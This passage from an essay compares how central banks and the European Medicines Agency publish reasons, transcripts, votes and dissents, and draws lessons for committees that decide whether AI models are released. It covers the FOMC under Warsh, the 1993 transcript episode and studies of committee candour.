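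Minutes that don't name speakers use words like "some" and "nearly all" to show how widely a view was held. The FOMC's October 2026 minutes reported that nearly all officials expected a rate rise in December, that "some" had wanted one in October, and that two had raised the possibility of a half-point increase (summarised in WFTV's *Fed minutes*, 2026). Nineteen officials take part and twelve vote, so a reader could not tell whether everyone who favoured the larger rise had a vote. In a committee as small as OpenAI's SSC, "some" would do little to conceal who held a view. Such a body might do better to set out the arguments on each side in full and give numbers only in its vote record.

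### The Federal Reserve says less

Warsh chaired his first FOMC meeting in June 2026. The committee's statement was 132 words long, down from 341 in April, according to Rugaber (2026), *Warsh's gamble*. The full text, reprinted in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026), gives the decision and the 12–0 vote, refers to the Fed's legal mandate and its 2% inflation goal, and describes the economy in a handful of sentences. It ends, "The Committee will deliver price stability." The committee removed a sentence hinting at future cuts. "That statement just gives you the facts as best we can judge it," Warsh told reporters, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady amid resurgent inflation*.

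The vote was unanimous, but policymakers were divided over what should come next. Forecasts that the Fed released the same day showed nearly half of them open to a rate rise later in the year, which readers could not have learned from the statement.

In September, after the Fed raised rates for the first time in more than three years, Warsh took questions for about 30 minutes. It was the shortest press conference after a scheduled meeting since regular ones began in 2011, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Warsh heeds own advice with record short press conference*. He has promised to continue the press conferences only until the end of 2026.

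In October Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on rates and no statement, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028 (The Standard's *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* (2026)). In November the Federal Reserve (2026) issued a revised 2027 calendar.

Warsh has consistently defended these changes. He thinks investors have come to depend on forward guidance, the Fed's hints about its next move. He would prefer them to study the data and form their own opinions, because market prices give the Fed no independent information if investors only repeat what it has told them. He has also said that guidance locks the Fed into a path, and he regards it as a tool for crises. On the calendar, he argues that a committee needs time to think about large questions. Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to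 bring major change to FOMC's 2027* (2026) reported that he called the schedule an "institutional choice" that affects the quality of the committee's deliberations.

His critics mostly worry about volatility and borrowing costs. George Pearkes, a strategist at Bespoke Investment Group, told Rugaber that guidance had kept markets calm and borrowing cheaper, though he estimated the effect on mortgage rates at perhaps a quarter of a percentage point. He also expected investors to pay more attention to speeches by the other 18 policymakers, so the public might have more voices to interpret if the chairman says less.

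The S&P 500 fell 1.2% on the day of the June meeting, and the two-year government bond yield rose from 4.05% to 4.16% by the next day. This is weak evidence against the shorter statement, because investors also learned at the time that many officials leaned towards higher rates.

In November, Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued more specifically that without better communication, investors cannot tell whether a quarter-point rise in December would lead to another in January. If they could, market rates would rise in advance and achieve some of the tightening the Fed wants. He gave this as one reason for preferring a half-point rise, so by his account the Fed may have to raise rates in larger steps because it explains less.

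Another worry about the new calendar is that dropping one vote could leave 12 weeks between scheduled chances to change rates, as Omair Sharif of the forecasting firm Inflation Insights calculated. The chairman or any three committee members can call an extra meeting, but Mint's *The Fed's plan for fewer policy meetings could bring more market whiplash* (2026) noted that investors tend to dislike unscheduled decisions.

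Much of this dispute is about predictions, and a launch body has little need to predict its own next decision. The part about reasons does apply to it. David Andolfatto, a former economist at the St. Louis Fed, told Rugaber that he agreed with Warsh about dropping forward guidance, but that the Fed needed to replace it with a contingency plan. Such a plan sets out how the committee would react if inflation persisted or a war disrupted supplies, without forecasting either event. It resembles the "reaction function" that Warsh asked the Bank of England to publish in 2014, but his own committee's June statement contains nothing like it. After the October press conference, Mint found little clarity about what would persuade policymakers to raise rates again.

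The October minutes, published three weeks later, gave much of the answer. Nearly all the officials had been expecting to raise rates at the next meeting, which could have been stated in one sentence on the day.

The strategy meetings may leave a larger gap in the public record. When asked what the Fed would publish after them, Warsh replied that "it's not obvious". A safety body will hold similar meetings, where it revises the thresholds that every later launch must meet but doesn't decide on any individual launch. If it published reasons only for its launch decisions, outsiders would see the thresholds change without learning why.

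### One report for each medicine

A launch decision concerns one company's product, so medicines regulation is a closer model than setting interest rates. In the European Union, companies apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for permission to sell many new drugs. A committee of experts, most nominated by the member states, assesses the application and gives an opinion. The European Commission then makes the legal decision.

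Under the EU's Regulation 726/2004, the European Medicines Agency must publish its committee's assessment of a drug, with reasons, after deleting commercially confidential information. This document, called a European public assessment report, covers in turn the drug's benefits, the uncertainties about those benefits, its risks and the uncertainties about those risks, and then explains how the committee weighed them. If members cannot agree, the committee's opinion must give the majority position and the divergent ones, with the grounds for each. The agency attaches the divergent positions to the report, with the names of the members who hold them.

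Published reasons can explain why a committee changed its decision, as they did for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. In July 2024 the committee recommended refusal because the drug slowed decline only modestly, which did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer asked for a re-examination, and that November the committee recommended approval for a narrower group, which left out patients with two copies of a gene that raises the risk. Patients would need brain scans before and during treatment. Anyone who had read the reasons for the refusal could see that the restriction addressed the concern about swelling and bleeding. Without published reasons, the reversal would have looked like giving in to lobbying.

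The agency's procedure also reveals informal delays like those Kolter described in court. The European report lists the dates on which the committee sent the company questions and received answers. When a company withdraws its application before the committee gives an opinion, the agency publishes the withdrawal and any assessment made so far.

Assessing a medicine takes most of a year, a period in which AI companies sometimes release several models, and the report can run to hundreds of pages. Safety tests for AI models also lack the long-established methods of drug trials. A launch body could still present its argument in the same order and attach disagreements, but in a shorter report.

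### The seven parts of a launch statement

Combining the practice of the central banks and the EMA gives a statement of reasons with seven parts. It could fit on a page or two, like the statement Warsh proposed in 2014.

| Part | What the body writes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release, limited release, delay or refusal, for which version of the model and from what date | Any central bank's announcement |
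| Standard applied | The rule or threshold, in words that allow comparison with the last case | The UK's inflation target; the EMA's weighing of benefits against risks |
| Evidence relied on | The tests, outside reviews and staff papers that members had before them | The Bank of England's stamped papers |
| Question in dispute | The point on which informed people disagreed, with the best argument on each side | Warsh's fuller minutes; the EMA's divergent positions |
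| Remaining uncertainty | What the tests could not settle | The EMA's separate headings for uncertainty |
| Conditions | Limits on users or uses, required safeguards, follow-up checks | The restriction and scans for lecanemab |
| What would reverse it | The result or event that would make the body reconsider | Warsh's "reaction function"; Andolfatto's contingency plan |

The decision looks like the easiest part, but an exact first line would have settled whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or dropped it.

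The body should name the question in dispute even after a unanimous vote, because a committee can agree on the outcome after a real argument. A good account also separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about how much risk to accept. For example, two members may agree that a safeguard stopped 97 of 100 test attacks but disagree about whether three failures are tolerable. More testing would not settle that disagreement, though it might settle one about whether the attacks were realistic.

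Companies will probably resist the last part, the published condition for reversal, more than the others. It gives a developer a reason to train its model to pass that particular test. Warsh's objection to guidance also applies, since a body may feel bound by a promise that new facts have made unwise. Both problems are smaller if the condition describes a kind of evidence instead of a date or a single score. "We will reconsider when two outside teams, using methods they choose, fail to get past the safeguard" commits the body to less than a pass mark would and is harder to game. Without a published condition, a delay can become an unannounced refusal.

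The body has to write the statement itself. Until 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration generally kept its letters refusing new drugs confidential and left companies to tell the public. In a 2015 BMJ paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. Companies had issued no press release for 11 of the letters. In seven letters the regulator had reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its announcement.

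### Why permission needs reasons too

If a body refuses a launch, the company has a reason to demand an explanation and the staff to argue with it. Those involved in an approval mostly got what they wanted, so they have less reason to ask for one. The customers and other members of the public whom a mistaken approval would harm took no part in the decision, and the body's statement may be the only account of it they get.

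The MPC used to explain only some of its decisions. The Bank said nothing at the time about most decisions to leave rates unchanged, so outsiders could not tell whether members had argued for hours or agreed in minutes. This happened in August 2014, when the vote was split. Carney remarked that year that deciding not to change policy "is also a decision". If a safety body explained only its refusals, outsiders could not tell whether any released model had passed after a hard argument or had barely been examined.

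Later events can also test an approval far more easily than a refusal. Suppose a body approves a model because it expects the safeguards to hold against patient attackers, and publishes that reason. Within months, users and outside researchers will have shown whether it was right, and readers can consider that record when they read its next statement.

The practical objection is that AI companies release models and updates so often that a body obliged to justify each one might soon be copying paragraphs from its last statement. The EMA eases this burden by updating a single report throughout a medicine's life, so a change to the product does not require a whole new report. A launch body could do the same, writing a full statement for a new model or a higher level of risk and a few lines for a minor update. It would still have to explain why the update was minor, as OpenAI would have had to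 do when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

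## Whether publishing the discussion makes it less candid

Members approve the wording of statements and minutes before publication, so they can leave out half-formed remarks. A transcript, a near-verbatim record usually published years later, removes that protection. Central bankers have long argued over whether transcripts make members less willing to speak their minds. In 1993 the Federal Reserve unintentionally created something close to an experiment on this question, and economists have been analysing the results ever since.

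### What an audience does to an expert

A committee is worth having mainly because its members know different things. In 2005 the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan found that groups did better than individuals in laboratory games that imitate the setting of interest rates. A group loses that advantage when its members stop telling one another what they know. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink, in which the members of a close-knit group care so much about agreeing that they stop examining alternatives. Each member keeps their doubts private and takes the others' silence for agreement.

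Pressure to agree comes from fellow members, so outside readers might relieve it. The economist Anne Sibert argued in 2006 that committees should stop members thinking as a group and encourage outsiders to examine how they decide, and she cited the MPC as a good example. But members who expect outsiders to read their words also think about how they will look, because an expert's next job and standing in the field depend on how able others think she is. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and it has two opposing effects.

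It can make her work harder. In a 1999 model by the economist Bengt Holmström, a person chooses how much effort a to put in during period t so that

g′(a) = Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h_t + s·h_ε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, …

The left side is the burden on a member of making a little more effort. The right side is what that effort adds to her reputation in later periods, where β is the weight she gives to the future, h_ε is how clearly outsiders can see her work, and h_t is how much they already know about her ability. If h_ε is 1, the first term in the sum is 1/2 for a newcomer with h_t = 1 and 1/10 for a veteran with h_t = 9. If publication doubles h_ε, the newcomer's term rises to 2/3 and the veteran's only to 2/11. Publication therefore gives both a reason to prepare better. This discipline effect is stronger for the newcomer.

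The conformity effect is that members disagree less because their words will be read. Suppose, for example, that 70% of AI models are safe and everybody knows it. Half of all experts are able and always judge a model correctly, while the other half do no better than a coin toss. An expert does not know which kind she is. A listener who assumes she is sincere will put the chance that she is able at 58% if she says "safe" and 38% if she says "dangerous", because able experts say "dangerous" less often than coin-tossers do. An expert who privately thinks a model is dangerous therefore looks more able if she says it is safe.

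Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) makes the general argument that publishing what an expert did, but not how things turned out, can leave everyone worse off. This happens when the expert ignores her own evidence and says what an able person would probably say, which makes the decision worse. Outsiders also find it harder to tell which experts are able, because they all say similar things.

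Publishing the outcome as well can restore honesty. In the example, an expert who turns out to be right has a 67% chance of being able, and one who turns out to be wrong is certainly not able. An expert who thinks the model dangerous has a 56% chance of being right, so she now does better by saying so. But if more than 75% of models are safe, a model she judges dangerous is still more likely to be safe, and she does better by saying "safe" whether or not the outcome is published. This is a problem for a safety body, which will mostly see models that are probably safe.

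Committee members also have a shared interest in presenting a united front. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Bauke Visser and Otto Swank assume that able experts tend to reach the same judgement. Open disagreement is then a sign that at least one member is probably not able, which harms the reputation of all of them. In their model, a committee can also look well informed by making the decision nobody expected, since outsiders will assume that only strong evidence could have moved it. If everyone expects a launch, concern for reputation could make a refusal slightly more attractive.

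Even in theory, publication does not make every expert conform. Gilat Levy showed in 2007 that when members know their own ability, publication can lead them to take contrary positions more often. The experts who conform in these models are unsure of their ability, so economists expect to find them among newcomers.

### October 1993

From the mid-1970s, the Federal Reserve's staff taped FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed near-verbatim transcripts and then recorded over the tapes. The staff kept a copy of each transcript in the archive, but members believed that neither the tapes nor the transcripts survived.

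Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House banking committee, was angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets. In October 1993 he called FOMC members to hearings. Most of them learned that transcripts of their meetings existed during a conference call on 15 October to prepare for the second hearing. Alan Greenspan, the Fed chairman, was evasive with the committee at first. He had warned Congress that if FOMC members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Under growing pressure, the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. It formally committed to releasing future ones in February 1995, but FOMC members could see that coming from late 1993.

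Researchers can compare what the same Federal Reserve committee members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the discussions would be published. The Fed did not decide to publish in order to improve the discussions, and the decision surprised most members, so its timing had little to do with how well the committee was working.

### Counting disagreement

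In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage asked whether FOMC members had become more reluctant to disagree. Formal votes were little help because the committee voted almost unanimously under Greenspan. Meade had instead read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member, in each policy discussion, accepted the interest rate Greenspan proposed or wanted a higher or lower one. This gave 1,205 preferences.

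According to Warsh's summary, voting members voiced 48 disagreements between 1989 and 1992, and 27 between 1994 and 1997. Members also became less willing to change their positions over time. Both changes fit the conformity effect, since someone who expects an audience has reason to avoid standing alone or contradicting what she said before.

The 44% fall is large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused it. The United States went through a recession in 1990 and 1991 and grew steadily in the later period, so there may have been less to disagree about. Greenspan's reputation was also rising, and that alone may have led members to defer to him more.

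### Comparing newcomers with veterans

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tried to separate the effect of publication from other influences on the committee by using the theory's prediction that newcomers should react more strongly than veterans. A recession or a dominant chairman affects the whole committee, but only career concerns give a clear reason for newcomers to change more than veterans.

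The economists first had to turn millions of words into numbers. Some measures were simple counts of the words, statements, questions and figures each member used. To measure content, they used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They had the program find 40 such groups, or topics, in the transcripts of Greenspan's 149 meetings, from 1987 to 2006. One was about inflation and another about trade. The program then calculated the share of each member's remarks that belonged to each topic. The economists used Meade's records to work out which topics went with disagreement, which let them estimate how likely any set of remarks was to come from somebody who disagreed with Greenspan.

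The economists also analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members took turns describing the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. The economists expected to see discipline mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

Their main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were members when the news broke. For each measure they estimated

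y_it = α_i + δ_t + η·FedExp_it + φ·(D_t × FedExp_it) + ε_it

Here y_it is some feature of what member i said at meeting t, such as the number of questions she asked. α_i is her usual level, included so that differences between talkative and quiet members are not mistaken for changes in behaviour. δ_t captures whatever affected everybody at that meeting, including the state of the economy. FedExp_it is the number of years she had worked anywhere in the Federal Reserve, and η is the ordinary effect of experience. D_t is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, and ε_it is what remains unexplained. The economists wanted to estimate φ, the change in the effect of a year's experience once members knew about the transcripts. Economists call this design difference-in-differences because it compares the change among newcomers with the change among veterans.

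For questions in the policy discussion, φ was 0.026 per year of experience. Newcomers therefore cut back by about half a question more per meeting than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. The table compares the main results with the simple before-and-after changes for all 19 members.

| Part of the meeting | Measure | Change for members on average | Extra change for a newcomer, against a colleague with 20 more years |
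|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Figures cited | +53% | +48% |
| The economy | Time spent on data | No clear change | +24% |
| Policy | Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy | Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Policy | Figures cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of not disagreeing | No clear change | +3.5% |

All percentages are relative to the average before November 1993. Members spoke less often but at greater length, with more figures and fewer questions, so the meeting became more like a series of short lectures. Newcomers changed most. When discussing the economy, they brought in more data and raised subjects their colleagues had left out, which suggests better preparation. After Greenspan proposed a policy, they withdrew from the exchange, covered fewer topics and disagreed less.

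Two details weaken these results. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up change in October 1990, when nothing had happened, to check whether newcomers were already drifting away from veterans. Almost none of the false effects was statistically significant. But the false effect on figures cited in the discussion of the economy was 47.5%, nearly the same size as the real one, and was insignificant only because it was imprecise. The count of figures is therefore weaker evidence of discipline than it looks. Time spent on data holds up better, since it moved the opposite way in the false test. The evidence for conformity is also weakened, because newcomers did not differ reliably from veterans when the economists used Meade's hand-coded disagreements in place of their estimate.

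### Why they think discipline won

Better preparation should make newcomers' remarks more informative, while conformity should make them less so. To estimate the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, reasoning that if a member's remarks contain more information, her colleagues should take up her subjects more often.

For every pair of members they calculated how closely the topics that one raised in discussing the economy matched the topics the other raised later in discussing policy. They rescaled these similarities so that each listener's added up to one. A member's score was then

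v_i = Σ_j W′_ij · v_j

where W′_ij is the rescaled similarity between speaker i and listener j. A member scores highly when people who themselves score highly take up her topics. Google's original method of ranking web pages, PageRank, uses the same idea, with links in place of topics. The economists also calculated a version that ran from one meeting to the next, and another for influence on Greenspan alone.

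After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the economists measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%. The economists gave this last result particular weight because he seldom lost an argument about policy. They concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

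The inference is not conclusive, because topics persist from one meeting to the next. A newcomer who echoes the committee in November will resemble what it says in December, so some of her measured influence could be imitation. That doubt applies less to the scores within a meeting, which start from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues. The measure also does not show whether colleagues were right to take up a subject. The economists say that their finding does not show that American monetary policy improved.

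### Two sceptics who disagree with each other

Warsh sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, and in his 2014 review he disputed the comparison on which the design rests. In his experience, newcomers' caution and eagerness to impress fade after an introductory period. By then most people are as comfortable and influential as they are going to be, and those who like to break with the consensus do so. If he is right, years of experience are a poor guide to how much a member worries about her reputation.

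Hansen and colleagues later tested this by excluding each member's first four meetings, about half a year. The results weakened somewhat but mostly held, which suggests that the difference between newcomers and veterans outlasts the settling-in period Warsh described.

He also doubted that all the argument happens in the formal meeting. Nineteen members and about 60 staff attend, so people talk in smaller groups beforehand, and hallway conversations between two or three members are common. The Fed's governors also meet every other week to discuss the economy, among other things. In theory, a committee that must publish its exact words will have its real argument informally first, and the official meeting will then show less disagreement than there was. The economists answered that the chairman used to visit the governors before meetings but not the presidents of the regional banks, and that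 their results grew stronger when they left the governors out. That makes the chairman's visits an unlikely explanation for the results, though it does not rule out other conversations.

Warsh still thought that the transcripts had contributed to duller meetings with more prepared speeches. Every FOMC meeting he attended took place under the new rule, so he had no direct experience of the earlier period. His best personal evidence came from listening in London to recordings that MPC members had never expected outsiders to hear.

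The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey analysed the transcripts and interviewed many FOMC members for her book *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013). She too found more set-piece speeches over time. But the timing of the shift did not fit well with the surprise of 1993, and she concluded that publication "quite possibly contributed" alongside other causes. A year later, commenting on the Bank of England review, she made a much stronger claim, that publication had largely replaced free discussion with canned speeches. (Her husband, Andrew Bailey, was then a deputy governor of the Bank.) The book's cautious version is the better guide because it takes the timing into account.

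Laboratory work removes some of these uncertainties, because an experimenter can change what outsiders see and keep everything else the same. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes compared committees under three levels of publicity. Participants received private information of differing quality, discussed it, voted, and stood to gain from looking well informed. Openness made them worse at pooling what they knew, both when they talked and when they voted, and the committees' error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Participants still shared more than the theory had predicted, so conformity was only partial.

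However, the experiment could find only harm from publicity, because it gave participants their information. They could not respond by preparing better, so the discipline effect could not appear. When committee members must gather information themselves, the FOMC evidence suggests that publicity makes at least some of them search harder.

Publication did not end disagreement at the Fed. In later transcripts, members still disagree more in discussion than in their votes, much as one would expect from their differing forecasts, and markets react when the minutes reveal this disagreement. The studies together suggest that transcripts probably made FOMC members better prepared and less spontaneous, and that they discouraged newcomers from arguing once the chairman had spoken.

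### A day without a record

If publication helps when members present prepared views and hurts when they argue, a committee could publish the prepared views and keep the argument private, as Warsh proposed for the MPC. He used a distinction between "inquiry" and "advocacy" from the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto. In inquiry, people share raw information, test one another's assumptions and welcome a minority view. In advocacy, they pick the evidence that suits their case and try to persuade. On the recordings, the first day of the committee's meetings sounded like inquiry and the second like advocacy.

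That is why he wanted no recording of the first day and delayed transcripts of the second. Hansen and colleagues support the split for their own reasons. Members have done their thinking by the second day and arrive with scripts, so conformity can do little further harm, and knowing that others will read their words may push them to argue better.

Warsh wanted the deferral period, the fixed delay before a record comes out, to be long enough for members to change their minds freely. If the Bank published transcripts while it was still raising rates, a member might cling to what she had said at the start. But he also wanted members to still be around, with reputations to protect, when their words appeared. British business cycles since 1955 had lasted about six years on average, and MPC members had served for about five. He also gave some weight to credit booms and busts, which take around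 13 years, and settled on a range of five to ten years, from which the Bank chose eight. He suggested keeping the sound recordings too and releasing them after 20 years, so that historians could check the transcripts.

The record has a gap where the committee was most uncertain. If a member raises a doubt on the first day, persuades nobody and leaves it out of her script on the second, it is recorded only if the minutes mention it, and members approve the minutes. That is probably tolerable for a rate decision, because anyone can look at the inflation figures afterwards and ask what went wrong. After a disastrous AI launch, investigators would want to know above all whether somebody had seen the danger and let it drop.

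### Would it suit an AI panel?

An AI panel has the same problem with commercial secrets as bank supervisors, but part of Warsh's scheme could still work for it. How much of the scheme would work depends on who sits on the panel and how fast it must decide.

In theory, both effects should be strongest on a new AI panel, because hardly any of its members will have a public record of deciding whether to release a model. Some will have less to prove because they made their reputations elsewhere, as Alan Blinder had when he joined the Fed in 1994 as a leading academic economist. The gain from discipline could also be larger than at the MPC, where Warsh found no lack of preparation. For example, the members of OpenAI's SSC might well ask the company more questions if they knew that those questions would one day be public.

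Members of an AI safety body would have different career concerns from those at the Fed, though. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to soften his opposition to the governors. An AI safety expert's next job may depend on one of a handful of companies, including the one whose model she is judging or its direct rivals. She would then have a reason to agree with the industry as well as with the chair. A member who hopes to work for a campaigning group would instead be tempted to make her warnings as dramatic as possible. A long delay before publication weakens both motives, because few employers will care what she said eight years ago.

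After eight years, however, the model will be off the market and the public will have lost most of its interest in whether the panel was right. For the MPC, the delay that protected members was roughly as long as outsiders needed to judge them. But outsiders can judge many AI launches after a year or two, while a panel member's career is still at risk, so a transcript delayed long enough to protect her would be useful only to historians.

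A small panel can also more easily move its discussion out of formal meetings. Two members talking privately make up half of a four-person panel, but only two of the 19 participants in FOMC meetings. Verbatim publication would tempt a small panel to settle matters by telephone and then meet to read out the result. The panel could at least note the date and subject of any conversation outside its meetings that bore on a decision. The note would not record what anyone said, but it would show readers that some of the discussion took place elsewhere.

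A panel needs a break between exploring a question and deciding it, but it can fit that into a single day, so time pressure is a less serious obstacle than it seems. The MPC's members had a night to think between the two days, while a company may want its answer by evening. Panel members could question the staff and the company in the morning, then write down their conclusions separately. Writing alone also guards against groupthink, because each member commits to a view before she learns what the majority thinks.

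The boundary between discussion and decision needs to be firm. Warsh found no clear line between the two at the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which was one of his reasons for leaving the committee out of his proposal. If an AI panel also lacks a clear line and records only its "decision", every awkward exchange will end up in the unrecorded discussion. The panel could prevent this by requiring in advance that each member state on the record her conclusion, her main reason and the evidence that would change her mind.

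Courts are a harder problem, at least for a committee inside a company. MPC members can trust the eight-year delay because the Bank has a freedom-of-information exemption. OpenAI could promise its committee the same delay, but that promise would not bind a lawyer with a subpoena, and Kolter has already had to testify about the SSC. Members of such a committee would sensibly assume that any transcript might become public within months and would speak more guardedly, so most of the benefit of the delay would be lost. A legislature could protect a public body's transcripts by law, so the second half of Warsh's scheme suits a national AI authority much better than a company's own committee.

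If a safety panel holds an unrecorded discussion, a warning that is raised and then dropped may leave no trace. A secretary could keep a numbered list of the concerns raised, without names, and the answer each one received. Members would lose little candour, since the list would not show who had asked a foolish question. An investigator could see whether anyone had raised a particular danger, and whether the panel had an answer before it approved the model's release.

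## Recorded votes and published dissents

A numbered list of concerns shows that a panel member raised a danger, but readers need the vote to know whether that member was still worried when the panel approved the model. A body can publish an attributed vote, which names who voted which way, or an unattributed vote, which gives only the count. It can also publish dissents, which are recorded votes or written opinions against its decision.

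### Four ways to report a vote

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) publishes the most. Its minutes first included members' own paragraphs in November 2025, when it voted five to four to keep the UK interest rate at 4%. The minutes, published in *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), list members alphabetically within each side, and the two sides wrote at about the same length.

The paragraphs also show differences among members who voted the same way. Four of the five who voted to hold feared that inflation would persist. The fifth, Governor Andrew Bailey, thought weak demand was the more likely problem but wanted more than one month of encouraging data before he voted to cut. A careful reader could work out that his vote would probably be the next to change. In December he voted for a cut, and the committee lowered the rate by five votes to four.

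Bailey told reporters at the launch of the new format that he was there to speak to the committee's collective decision and not to the individual paragraphs (Bailey, 2025, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*). Investors whom the Bank consults responded to the changes largely positively (Bank of England, 2025, *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting*). They earn money by predicting the Bank's next move, so they would welcome almost any new information about it.

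The statement the FOMC issues after each meeting names the dissenters and briefly gives the rate they preferred, and dissenters who want to explain their votes do so separately. After the committee cut rates in October 2025, Jeffrey Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, published a statement explaining his dissent, which Fox Business' *Fed president explains vote against interest rate cut* (2025) reported at length. He argued that a quarter-point cut would do little for a job market that technology and demographics were changing, but could do lasting harm if people began to doubt the 2% inflation target. Members who vote with the majority publish no such individual explanations, so readers get their reasoning from a text they all had to accept.

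The Reserve Bank of Australia began publishing vote counts in July 2025. That month's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* ended with a count of six in favour and three against, without names or any account of what the three had wanted. An official review of the bank had recommended this form, arguing that a count shows how close a decision was, whereas named votes could stifle frank discussion and expose members to lobbying (quoted in The Adviser). The board's minutes, published two weeks later, give the minority's reasons without names. In November 2026 the board again split six to three, over a rate rise to 4.85%, and the minority pointed to the delayed effects of earlier rises and the risk to jobs (EconoTimes, *Australia's Central Bank Minutes Show 6-3 Split on Rate Increase*, 2026).

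The European Central Bank still does not publish its votes. Its president sometimes describes the level of agreement, which can be as revealing as a count. In June 2024 Christine Lagarde told reporters that all the governors but one had supported a cut. Robert Holzmann, the head of Austria's central bank, soon revealed that he was the exception.

Some bodies decide by consensus and so have no votes to publish. Warsh noted in 2014 that the board of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, worked this way. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does too, a rule requiring it to publish its votes would have no effect unless it began holding them.

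### Buiter against Issing

The European Central Bank chose secrecy at the start and had to defend it almost at once. In 1999, a few months after the bank began setting interest rates, the economist Willem Buiter attacked its practice in an article called *Alice in Euroland*. Buiter was then a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, whose votes the Bank of England published by name, and he wanted the ECB to publish individual votes and minutes. He argued mainly that unelected officials whose decisions can put people out of work should answer for those decisions, and that an individual cannot do so when the public knows only that "the Council" decided. Outsiders also cannot tell which members have judged well and which have judged badly.

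Otmar Issing, the bank's chief economist, replied the same year in an article subtitled *Willem in Euroland*. The Governing Council included the heads of 11 national central banks, who were supposed to think about the euro area as a whole. If the bank published their votes, each country's newspapers would check whether its governor had voted for the rate that suited the home economy. Governments have a say in choosing the governors and could press them to vote accordingly, so publishing votes might create the national bias it was meant to expose. Issing preferred to let the public judge the Council as a body, by whether it kept prices stable.

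Both men assumed that a governor's vote can be kept from the people who might punish him for it. But a finance minister can ask his governor how he voted, and a governor who wants another term may well tell him, in which case the vote is secret only from the public.

An AI panel is likely to have members with outside employers or shareholdings, and the two create different problems. If a member is a professor whose laboratory depends on grants from the company whose model she is judging, the company could put pressure on her, as a home government could in Issing's argument, and a secret vote would protect her. If she owns shares in the company, nobody is pressing her, and a secret vote would only hide from the public that she voted in her own financial interest. Buiter's argument is clearly stronger than Issing's in this second case, though it would be better still to keep her off the decision.

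For a committee inside a company, even the professor's argument favors disclosure. Most of the SSC's members have also sat on the company's board, so management would hardly need a published record to find out who had opposed a launch. Withholding the names from readers, who cannot dismiss members, would not protect members from colleagues who can make their lives difficult.

Issing's argument is stronger for a national panel that borrows experts from universities and industry. Such a panel could publish the vote count and the minority's reasons on the day of the vote and add the names two or three years later, when most members will have changed jobs or finished their terms. It would need more members than the SSC for the count not to reveal how individuals voted. It could also publish each member's financial interests at the start, as the EU requires of its scientific panel.

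### Who dissents

MPC members have often dissented even though their votes are published by name. By 2014, about half of the committee's meetings had ended with at least one dissent, and members had outvoted the Governor nine times. Warsh considered the rule of one member, one vote the best antidote to groupthink.

At the FOMC, dissent depends heavily on where a member works. In a 2014 article, St. Louis Fed economists Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock counted 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013, 72 of them by presidents of the regional reserve banks. The governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, had almost stopped dissenting.

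Between 1957 and 2013 governors dissented 208 times and presidents 241 times, but from 1994 on the counts were only 4 and 72. Their jobs alone do not explain this gap, because before 1994 governors dissented more often than presidents, by 204 to 169. One plausible explanation is that governors moved their arguments to earlier meetings among themselves. The presidents have their own economists and boards of directors, and they meet the chairman less often. They also tend to want tighter policy, which was the aim of about 78% of their dissents over the whole period, against 28% of the governors'.

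Dissents by governors have since returned. The table gives some of the split votes of 2025 and 2026.

| FOMC meeting | Decision and vote | Who dissented, and what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No change, 9–2 | Governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman: a cut |
| October 2025 | Cut, 10–2 | Governor Stephen Miran: a larger cut; Schmid: no cut |
| April 2026 | No change, 8–4 | Miran: a cut; three others: no hint of future cuts |
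| July 2026 | No change, 9–3 | Presidents Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan: a rise |
| October 2026 | No change, 10–2 | Governor Lisa Cook and Hammack: a rise |

In October 2025, Fed members dissented in opposite directions at one meeting for only the third time since 1990, according to Newsmax's *Rare Split Emerges as Fed Moves to Cut Rates* (2025). The four dissents in April 2026 were the most since 1992 (Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent*). Warsh, by then the Fed's chairman, welcomed the three dissents in July as the "good family fight" he had hoped for (Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents*).

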